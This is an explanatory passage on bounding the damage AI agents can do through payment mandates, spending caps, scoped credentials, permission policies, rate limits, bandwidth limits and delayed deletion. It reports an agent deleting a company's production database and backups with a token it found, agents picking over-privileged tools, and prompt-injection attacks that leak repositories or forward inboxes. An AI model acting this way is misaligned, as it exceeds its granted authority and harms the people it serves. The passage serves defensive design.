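When an agent shops on someone's behalf, the seller and the card company need proof that the customer agreed to the price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through a signed document called a mandate. For example, *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a request to buy two concert tickets as soon as they become available, for no more than $1,000. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

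Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user reviews and approves the conditions for a purchase in an interface that must not rely on a language model. This creates an "open" mandate, which contains the conditions and the agent's public key, tying it to that agent. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for the exact purchase and sends both mandates to the company that holds the user's payment details. That company releases the details only if the signatures are valid and the purchase meets the user's conditions. The check against the conditions must run in ordinary deterministic code, so that persuasive text on a web page cannot get a higher price accepted.

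The worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a ceiling of $200, one permitted shop and a one-hour expiry time, and the agent buys something for $199. The ceiling applies to each payment, so for repeated purchases the user can add a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The checking software then keeps a running total and rejects any payment that would take the total over the budget.

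Under AP2, an agent may not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, which should stop it from using the same authorisation for several purchases. A compromised agent could ignore this rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the limit is dependable only if the companies checking the mandates keep their own record of what the agent has spent. AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not yet offer a standard way to divide a signed budget.

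AP2 defines the spending ceiling in whole cents, so the worked example shows $200 as 20000. But a shorter example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would allow a payment a hundred times too large.

### Late metering

Ye and Tan's software can be late by one model call, but a cloud provider's billing data can be late by hours. If an agent spends at a rate $r$ and the meter reports its spending after a delay $d$, then

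$$\text{overshoot} = r \times d$$

The agents that ran up the $47,000 bill spent an average of about $178 an hour. They would have reached a $1,000 limit in under six hours. If the meter had been twelve hours behind, they would have spent roughly another $2,100 before it showed that they had reached the limit, for a total of about $3,100. With a five-minute delay, the overshoot would have been about $15. The overshoot is also proportional to the spending rate, which agents can raise quickly by starting more work in parallel. Twenty systems spending at this rate on the same twelve-hour meter would together overshoot by about $43,000.

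Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, can set a budget that sends an alert or takes an automatic action at a chosen threshold, such as removing permission to create more resources. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours after the previous update, and warns that spending may pass the threshold before the alert arrives. An automatic action can also fail to stop the spending. If it shuts down a server in a group that AWS scales automatically, the scaling software restarts or replaces the server. AWS therefore recommends a second action that removes the permission used to launch the servers.

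Google Cloud offers budgets that only send alerts and, in a public preview announced in July 2026, spend caps that pause a service. Each cap covers one project and one of four eligible services, including the Gemini models, for a calendar month. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, writes that billing data can take hours to reconcile, but caps on AI services take effect within minutes. The caps use estimated costs because, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs sometimes take more than a day to appear. After a cap pauses a service, requests already under way still finish, fixed charges such as storage continue, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap.

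Google advises setting the cap slightly below the true limit. The margin needs to be at least the highest likely rate of spending times the billing delay. At $178 an hour with a twelve-hour delay, the margin would be $2,136, more than the entire $1,000 budget, so no threshold could keep the bill within it. Another remedy, described in Snowflake's *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025), is to update the budget every hour, which uses more computing. When an action's maximum cost is known in advance, reserving that amount before the action works better because the software doesn't have to wait for the bill.

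An agent with permission to manage billing could remove its own spending cap. If someone lifts an active Google spend cap, it stays off for the rest of that month unless they also raise the amount. Moving the project to another billing account deletes the cap.

### Harms that money does not measure

A spending limit works best when the harm is the spending itself, as with unwanted purchases and runaway computing bills. It would not have stopped the agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, because deleting a database costs nothing. A token budget would hardly have helped either, since the command takes only a few tokens. A limit on outgoing payments doesn't prevent an agent from losing money by charging too little, as Anthropic's model Claude did when it ran a small shop in an experiment called Project Vend. An email that tricks a customer into revealing a password would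 also get past a budget, because the budget counts only what the agent's owner spends, which is almost nothing for an email, and leaves out the harm to the customer.

Ye and Tan's contract can include any number of resources, so a designer could add a limit of ten deletions. But the designer would have to think of deletion first, and deleting ten databases would count the same as deleting ten temporary files.

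### Agents that can earn money

Some agents receive money as well as spend it. Suppose the shop's agent also resells returned kettles and may use the proceeds. If its £2,000 cap applies to net spending (payments minus income), earning £10,000 allows it to pay out £12,000. A cap on gross spending counts only payments, so the agent can pay out at most £2,000 however much it earns.

A net cap, which limits spending minus income, reliably limits the shop's loss only if the income is final and really belongs to the shop. Suppose a fraudster pays in £10,000 with a stolen card and persuades the agent to send £12,000 elsewhere. The shop is £2,000 worse off at first, but the card company can later take back the £10,000, so the shop loses the full £12,000. Customers' deposits raise a similar problem, since the shop may have to return them. A net cap also leaves total spending unlimited, and some harms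 depend on that total. For example, the agent could pay for computing power on which to run copies of itself.

AP2's cumulative budget is a gross limit, because it adds up past payments without deducting refunds. Google's faster spend caps also use gross costs, before credits and discounts, though Google does this for speed. AWS lets customers choose whether to include refunds, so someone using its budgets to limit an agent should exclude them. Returning an unused reservation does not weaken a gross cap, because that money never left the account.

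A gross cap gets in the way of some ordinary business. If the agent buys a fridge for £1,500 and returns it the same day for a full refund, it has only £500 left to spend, and a manager may have to restore the rest. The cap also needs to cover every account the agent can pay from, so it is safest to send the agent's income to an account it cannot use. Otherwise an agent that sought money as a means to other goals, as in Turner's account of power, could loosen its own limit by earning more.

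## Scoped credentials and tool permissions

Unlike a spending cap, a credential without delete permission stops an agent from deleting a database, provided that the agent cannot find another credential with that permission.

When software sends a request to a service, it includes a credential that the service uses to determine whether to carry out the request. How much an agent can do with a credential depends on who can use it, which actions it permits on which resources, when it expires, and whether trusted software can derive a narrower one from it for part of a job.

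An agent may have its own identity, or it may act for a user with authority the user has passed on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether they may make it. A payment service that knows a request came from the shop's agent still has to check whether the agent may pay this refund. Many tokens don't establish identity, because anyone who has a copy can use them.

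A credential can allow far more actions, on far more resources, than a task requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, which stores software projects in repositories. With an older type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. An attacker can exploit the remaining access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A newer type of token, limited to reading one repository, would have prevented this.

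GitHub can also issue tokens that expire after an hour. Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten token can be used, but an agent can delete a database with a single request while its token is still valid.

If a credential permits a set $P$ of actions on resources until time $T$, a credential derived from it should permit a set $P'$ until time $T'$, where

$$P' \subseteq P \qquad \text{and} \qquad T' \le T$$

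Suppose the shop's agent may read all orders and make refunds for the next hour, and it asks a sub-agent to check whether a parcel has arrived. The sub-agent needs read access to one order for perhaps five minutes. The software that issues credentials checks that the agent's own credential covers this request, then gives the sub-agent a token that does not allow refunds. Some older systems relied on each program to narrow its own credentials before passing them on. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that a language-model agent is not trustworthy enough to do this, so software outside the agent has to narrow the credentials.

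Permissions differ from budgets in that sharing them does not use them up, so the shop still needs a shared cap on refunds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent deleted the production database and its backups. The production database held the live data of PocketOS's customers.

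PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume holding the database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the token in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* as one for managing internet domains, but it gave access to all of PocketOS's infrastructure on Railway. A report in the AI Incident Database adds that Railway's API did not ask for confirmation or check which environment the request would affect. The same request also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

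Railway later recovered the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad cites Railway as saying it used off-site disaster backups. If so, PocketOS got its data back because the token gave no access to one copy. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway has also extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests from programs.

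The token was meant for managing domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. This can happen because the service checks the permissions attached to a token, not the purpose its owner had in mind or wrote in a label. Railway's software accepted the agent's request as it would have accepted the same command from a person. PocketOS may have had no way to narrow the token's permissions. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes creating a Railway project token to try the process, and finding no option to limit its scope and no prominent warning about its power.

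The damage an agent can do depends on the actual scope of every credential it can find, including those that nobody meant to give it. Parkinson and colleagues call this combined scope the agent's effective authority. If PocketOS had given the agent a token that worked only in staging, the agent could still have read the other token from the disk, so its effective authority would have included the production database. The company could have prevented the deletion by using a token that was actually limited to domains, if Railway had offered one, or by keeping production tokens off that machine.

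Excess permissions are common in ordinary software too. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. They also cite a security vendor's finding that the identities it examined across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Settings pages may not show a token's full scope, but an owner can find out more by using the token to attempt forbidden actions on disposable resources.

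### The confused deputy

The PocketOS agent apparently used the token on its own initiative. An agent can also misuse its authority because someone without that authority asks it to. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent for the delivery address on order 2077, which belongs to somebody else. The customer cannot read the order database, but the agent can. The database receives a valid request from an authorised program, with no sign of whom the agent is acting for, so it returns the address and the agent passes it on to the customer.

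In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) call language-model agents "confused deputies by construction", because the agents act on instructions in ordinary language that may come from an attacker. As with emails, the shop can reduce the problem by limiting the agent to the logged-in customer's record, using a token that lets it read only that customer's orders. A request for order 2077 then fails, however persuasive the message is.

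Checking the user's authority doesn't help when the agent works for someone with wide access. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward everything to an outsider. She is allowed to forward her own email, so the check would pass. Surapani and colleagues recommend that software check two records together before each tool call. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where the information behind the request came from. In this case, the request to forward the inbox came from an email by a stranger, who has no authority over the inbox. Least privilege also helps, because the agent can summarise an inbox without permission to send email.

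### Where software can restrict access

Software can restrict an agent at several points between the model and the data. The arguments of a tool call are its details, such as the amount of a refund and the card that receives it.

| What the software restricts | Example for the shop's agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | No refund tool until a customer reports a fault | Misuse of the tool once it appears |
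| Calls it may make | No changes to prices | A permitted call with harmful details |
| Arguments of those calls | At most £50, and only to the card that paid for the order | A refund for a false complaint |
| Data that tools return | Delivery status without the address | Disclosure of the remaining data |
| Authority passed to sub-agents | One order, for five minutes | Sub-agents pooling what they have read |

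Iyer and Babu's method controls which tools an agent can see. A high-risk tool appears only when the task needs it and a trusted step has confirmed that its use is authorised. An agent summarising a message never sees the tools for sending or deleting email, so an instruction planted in the message cannot lead it to use them. If the task is to send an email, the sending tool appears after a trusted step confirms the recipient. The software must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model can request a tool it has not seen.

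In a controlled test, this method eliminated calls to the high-risk tools that the planted instructions targeted. The result depended on attackers being unable to forge the authorisation, and the defence failed when text in an email could mark a recipient as confirmed. The method also doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a tool once its use has been legitimately authorised.

Restricting the data that tools return matters because an agent keeps what it has read. If the shop revokes access to an order after the agent has seen the address, the address remains in the conversation and the agent can still disclose it.

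### Changing permissions during a task

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's needs are known only when it receives a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write.

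*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts permissions as a task proceeds. It checks every tool call against a policy, a list of rules that each allow or forbid calls to one tool when their arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid calls take priority, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more, but deterministic code checks the calls.

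In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for an email with that title from a particular sender.

1. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy model proposes letting the agent read emails, look up Slack details and send Slack messages. This update expands the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
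2. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is "alice". The policy model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This update narrows the permissions, so the system applies it automatically.
3. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this deceives the policy model, it may propose letting the agent send email. That would be another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.
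4. The instruction deceives the agent, which tries to forward the inbox. No rule allows it to send email, so the system blocks the call and returns an error message.
5. The agent sends the summary to "alice" on Slack, as the policy allows.

To distinguish narrowings from expansions, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that there are none. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, replacing $P$ with $P'$ is a narrowing when

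$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and an expansion otherwise. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to £50. If the new limit is £40, there is no such call, and the system can apply the update. If the new limit is £60, a £55 refund is one such call, so the update needs approval. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one is also an expansion.

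The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. It holds even if an attacker controls every update the policy model proposes. But it restricts only changes to the policy, and the first policy may already allow too much.

### Progent's results against prompt injection

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten scenarios, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both, the agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as they did without Progent. On AgentDojo, a defence that removed whole tools without considering their arguments let more attacks through than Progent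 did and made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval. In the main tests, the system approved all of these automatically to simulate a careless user, so monotonic confinement had no practical effect on those results. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could have planted. With that policy fixed, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded.

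These figures measure how often prompt injection succeeds, not how much harm it does. An attack that empties a bank account and one that posts an unwanted message each count as one success, so losses may not fall in proportion to the success rate. The figures also exclude the damage an agent can do by misunderstanding its task.

Progent does not stop attacks that need only the permissions required for the task. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, a seller can plant text that persuades the agent to choose a worse one. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell the tools apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

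Rules about tools are also harder to write when one tool can do almost anything. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request with curl, a general program for contacting web services. A rule against a tool called "delete volume" would not have applied, and a rule allowing curl would have needed conditions on the address and content of each request. If the token had been limited to domains, Railway would have refused the deletion whichever program requested it.

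### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan tested a simpler approach, in which software chooses from fifteen fixed permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. An agent receives a permission only if its department's role includes it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and company policy does not prohibit the combination. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model, on 500 written tasks for an invented company with six departments and tested it on another 100.

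Each permission has a risk weight from 1 to 3, and an agent with all fifteen has a total exposure of 31. Limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of this exposure. The reduction was small because a role has to cover everything the department might do. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%. But this figure also counts permissions the classifier removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%.

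The classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, did so in 11%, but it granted unnecessary permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the classifier. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a system would be deployable only if it withheld a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. Neither model met this standard at any setting tested.

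The classifier also depends on a task description that no one has tampered with. If an attacker adds a request for customer records to the description, the classifier will grant access to them. The department's role then limits the damage, which is a reason to keep it even though it removes much less exposure by itself.

### Choosing more privilege than necessary

An agent still chooses among the tools its credentials allow. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more privilege than a task needs. They built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools that can complete it, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the checks. The ordinary tools return temporary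 errors unrelated to privileges, so the agent has to decide whether to retry, try another ordinary tool or use a higher-privilege one.

Six of the eleven models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an ordinary one remained untried. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Errors made agents more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but in 35 after trying two ordinary tools.

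Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. In one model, it lowered the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

The exact rates depend on the set-up. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9%, compared with 55.9% in the earlier study, and DeepSeek-v3.2's was 18.6%, compared with 31.8%, which put both below the 30% mark. The studies differed in the order of the tools and in how the models were run. Llama also often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which ended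 the run. The finding about six of eleven models is good evidence that the behaviour is common, but a weak guide to how often a particular model will do it.

The measure also leaves out some unnecessary escalation because it stops counting once an agent has tried every ordinary tool, even though retrying any of them would have worked in the rerun. Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0% by this measure but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

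Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether agents choose tools better when each tool's description states its privilege level. They compared these labels with an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry failed tools before escalating. The results below are for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model.

| Added information | Escalated before trying all ordinary tools | Escalated at any point | Completed the task without escalating |
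|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mainly delayed escalation. The agent tried more of the ordinary tools before using a high-privilege one. Labels showing response times instead of privileges did not reduce early escalation in any of the eight models, so extra text alone cannot explain the improvement. But even with both the labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B escalated in 39.3% of scenarios. None of the 544 tasks needed a high-privilege tool, so an owner could have prevented all the escalation by removing those tools, without making any task impossible.

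### Elastic least privilege

Some tasks do need extra authority for a short time. For these, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others from a range that its owner has approved. Each loan expires after a set time and draws on a budget that refills gradually. The cost per minute at time $t$ is

$$\rho_t = s_t \sum_g h_g w_g$$

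where the sum covers all borrowed permissions. The weight $w_g$ reflects the power of permission $g$, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor $h_g$ is at least 1 and is higher when the agent has recently made many requests. The multiplier $s_t$ is also at least 1 and rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions.

In a worked example, an agent borrows permission to read some code to find out why a program will not build. This costs 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it also borrows permission to write, which raises the cost to 14 units a minute. Six minutes later it returns both permissions. The total is 9 + 84 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

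The system revokes all loans when the budget reaches zero, which limits how much authority an agent can hold and for how long. An agent that starts with a full budget of 600 units and regains 5 units a minute can spend at most 900 units in an hour, unless its owner approves more. At the lowest possible charging rate, that would cover fifteen read permissions for the whole hour.

In a simulated attack, a planted instruction led an agent to request access to one private repository after another. It gained access to eight, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. A separate rule on combinations stopped it from publishing the code. The researchers chose the numbers in both examples to illustrate the proposal, and have not tested the complete system with real agents.

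The proposal has the system show the agent how much of its budget each permission uses, in the hope that it will choose permissions that use less and return those it no longer needs. The experiment with privilege labels gives this idea only modest support. The limit on borrowing does not depend on the agent's choices, because software outside the agent revokes the loans. But that software can revoke only the permissions it has issued, so it would not have covered the token on the PocketOS user's machine. The budget also limits how long an agent has access rather than how much harm it can do, and an agent can copy a secret in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recommend banning a permission outright, or requiring approval for each use, when nobody could undo its misuse.

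## Rate limits, delays and reversible actions

The shop's agent needs a credential that allows refunds, but the credential does not limit how quickly the agent issues them. A daily cap limits the total, but the agent could reach it within seconds, before anyone has looked at the first refund. A rate limit spreads actions out, which gives a person or a monitoring program time to step in. A delay before a single action takes effect gives someone time to cancel it.

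### The token bucket

Software often enforces a rate limit with a method called the token bucket. A token here is a permit for one action, unrelated to the tokens that measure text or serve as credentials. The bucket holds at most $b$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens per unit of time. Each action uses one token, and the software refuses any action that finds the bucket empty. A full bucket gains nothing more, so an agent cannot save up a larger burst by staying idle. In a period of length $t$, the agent can use the tokens already in the bucket and those that arrive:

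$$\text{actions in time } t \le b + rt$$

AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes such limits for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers. For one type of read-only request, the bucket holds 100 tokens and gains 20 a second. A customer can make 100 of these requests at once and then 20 a second, or up to 1,300 in a minute. An empty bucket refills in five seconds if the customer stops making requests.

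A single request can affect many servers, so for some actions AWS also limits the number of servers. A customer can permanently shut down up to 1,000 servers at once and another 20 each second. An agent with this permission could destroy 2,200 servers in its first minute, and a company with 300 could lose them all without reaching the limit. AWS sets these limits to keep the service fast and share it fairly, not to protect customers from their own software. It also applies them separately in each geographical region and raises them on request. A company that wants to limit damage has to add a much lower limit of its own.

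A refusal may only delay a harmful action, because AWS's programming tools automatically retry requests that exceed the limit. But repeated refusals can serve as a warning, and AWS lets customers set an alarm for when they approach a limit.

### The time to notice and stop

Suppose one action can do at most $h$ harm. If someone needs $t_{\text{notice}}$ to discover that the agent is misbehaving and $t_{\text{stop}}$ to halt it, then

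$$\text{loss} \le h\,\bigl(b + r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{stop}})\bigr)$$

The bound assumes that every action in that time does as much harm as it can. If a spending meter reports late, the overshoot past the limit is calculated the same way, but without the initial burst.

The table applies the bound to refunds of £50. The weekend runs from 6 pm on Friday to 9 am on Monday, or 63 hours.

| Time until someone stops the agent | No limit, one refund a second | Burst of 10, then 6 an hour | Burst of 10, then 1 an hour |
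|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | £3,000 | £500 | £500 |
| One hour | £180,000 | £800 | £550 |
| A weekend | £11,340,000 | £19,400 | £3,650 |

When someone intervenes within a minute, almost all of the loss comes from the size of the bucket. The refill adds to the loss over time, matching the bucket's contribution after $b/r$, which is 100 minutes for the limit of six an hour, and accounting for most of the loss over a weekend. A shop with a fast alarm therefore gains most from a smaller bucket, while one that closes at weekends gains most from a slower refill.

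To keep the weekend's loss to £2,000 while still allowing a burst of ten refunds, the shop would have to allow only one further refund about every two hours. That would delay refunds to honest customers on a busy weekday. The shop could instead apply this slower rate only when nobody is at work, or keep its daily cap of £2,000 alongside the original rate limit. The weekend falls across four calendar days, so the cap would limit the loss to £8,000.

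### Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a system acting faster than people could stop it comes from automated trading. On 1 August 2012 a software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, more than $460 million. The software was ordinary code, not a language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to SMARS, a program that split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges.

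Knight stopped using Power Peg, a function of SMARS, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012 Knight began installing code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once activated it. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the missed server. Without a working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

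In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks and moved 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute, but only $115 a trade. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of individual orders would probably have let nearly all of them through.

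Knight had warnings and limits, but none stopped these orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read such messages. The account where the positions built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. SMARS also had no adequate check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Elsewhere in the firm, Knight had software that shut down certain trading strategies when they exceeded a limit on profits and losses.

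Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but stopping the system took much longer. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, and its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running Power Peg as well. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Such a procedure shortens $t_{\text{stop}}$ because nobody has to find the cause first.

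### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital thresholds, which apply to the total for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is out of bounds, either singly or "over a short period of time". The broker must have direct and exclusive control over its financial controls, so a customer cannot loosen them. It must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

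The rule sets no dollar amounts. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers choose their own thresholds but should be prepared to show how each one meaningfully limits their exposure. If any electronic system helps carry out an order, the check before the trade must be automatic. A broker that uses separate control systems for several exchanges has to coordinate them, since each would otherwise count only part of the total. The same conditions apply to an agent's spending cap.

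Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that it complied. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks quoted live prices from test data. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. After the larger loss, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

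### Limits on outbound data

A rate limit can also protect something by making it slow to steal. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights fill a very large file, so stealing them can take a long time if the rate at which data can leave is limited.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold model weights. ASL-3 is a set of stricter protections in the company's safety policy, first applied in 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the rate limit eventually to be low enough that an attacker who had broken through other defences would still find it very hard to remove the weights before someone noticed.

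Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take 100 days. If the security team noticed the theft after two weeks, the thief would have 140 gigabytes, or 14% of the weights.

Legitimate traffic also uses part of the allowance. If it normally takes nine of the ten gigabytes, a thief who wants to avoid disrupting it can take only one gigabyte a day and needs 1,000 days. The defender therefore benefits from keeping the allowance close to normal use, which requires knowing what data normally leaves and why. Anthropic reports that introducing the limit forced it to learn this, and that the knowledge improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

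Compressing the file to half its size would halve the time. Ten exits with separate allowances would cut 100 days to ten, so the limit has to cover all exits together. The limit also does little to protect small files. Ten gigabytes a day is about 116 kilobytes a second, and at 200 bytes per customer, the shop's 40,000 names and addresses could be sent out in just over a minute.

In its longer report on the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic called the bandwidth controls preliminary and experimental. It designed the measures to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and similar attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or attackers working for nation states. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The announcement gives no figure for the limit and reports no test of how long a theft would take, so it is evidence of a plausible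 design but not of how well it works.

### Delays and soft deletion

Slowing an agent down doesn't help if its first action is irreversible. Delaying the effect of such an action can make it reversible for a time. With soft deletion, the software makes data unavailable when it receives a deletion request but erases the data only after a set period. Until then, the owner can restore them.

Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's database, used to delay deletions made on its website by 48 hours, but not those made through its programming interface (API). A Railway employee explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), to a customer whose storage volume had disappeared on 13 April. The company's documentation stated that API deletions were permanent. The delay therefore applied to most deletions by people but not to those by software, including the PocketOS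 agent's. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, following a principle Abdelwahab describes as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". He writes that the company now delays the deletion of a volume's backups as well.

During the 48 hours, the volume is "effectively frozen", according to an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another support thread. The data still exist, but nobody can use them normally until someone restores the volume. According to a second automated reply, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), not even Railway's staff can shorten the period. This helps protect against a misbehaving agent, which could otherwise delete a volume and then ask to skip the wait.

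Delaying deletion is also inconvenient. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer complains that a volume awaiting deletion still counted towards a storage limit, so the customer could not install a replacement. Restoring a database also does not make up for the hours it was unavailable.

A delay can be combined with a rate limit. Suppose the shop holds each refund for a time $D$ before sending the money, and someone stops the agent and cancels the waiting refunds at time $T$ after the first bad one. If $T$ is less than $D$, no money has left. Otherwise, only refunds requested in the first $T-D$ have gone out, so

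$$\text{loss} \le h\,\bigl(b + r\,(T-D)\bigr) \qquad \text{when } T \ge D$$

If the shop allows a burst of ten refunds and six more an hour, a 48-hour delay cuts the most it can lose over the 63-hour weekend from £19,400 to £5,000. A 72-hour delay would reduce that to zero, but honest customers would wait three days for their money. Knight could not have used such a delay, because its customers wanted their orders carried out at the current price.

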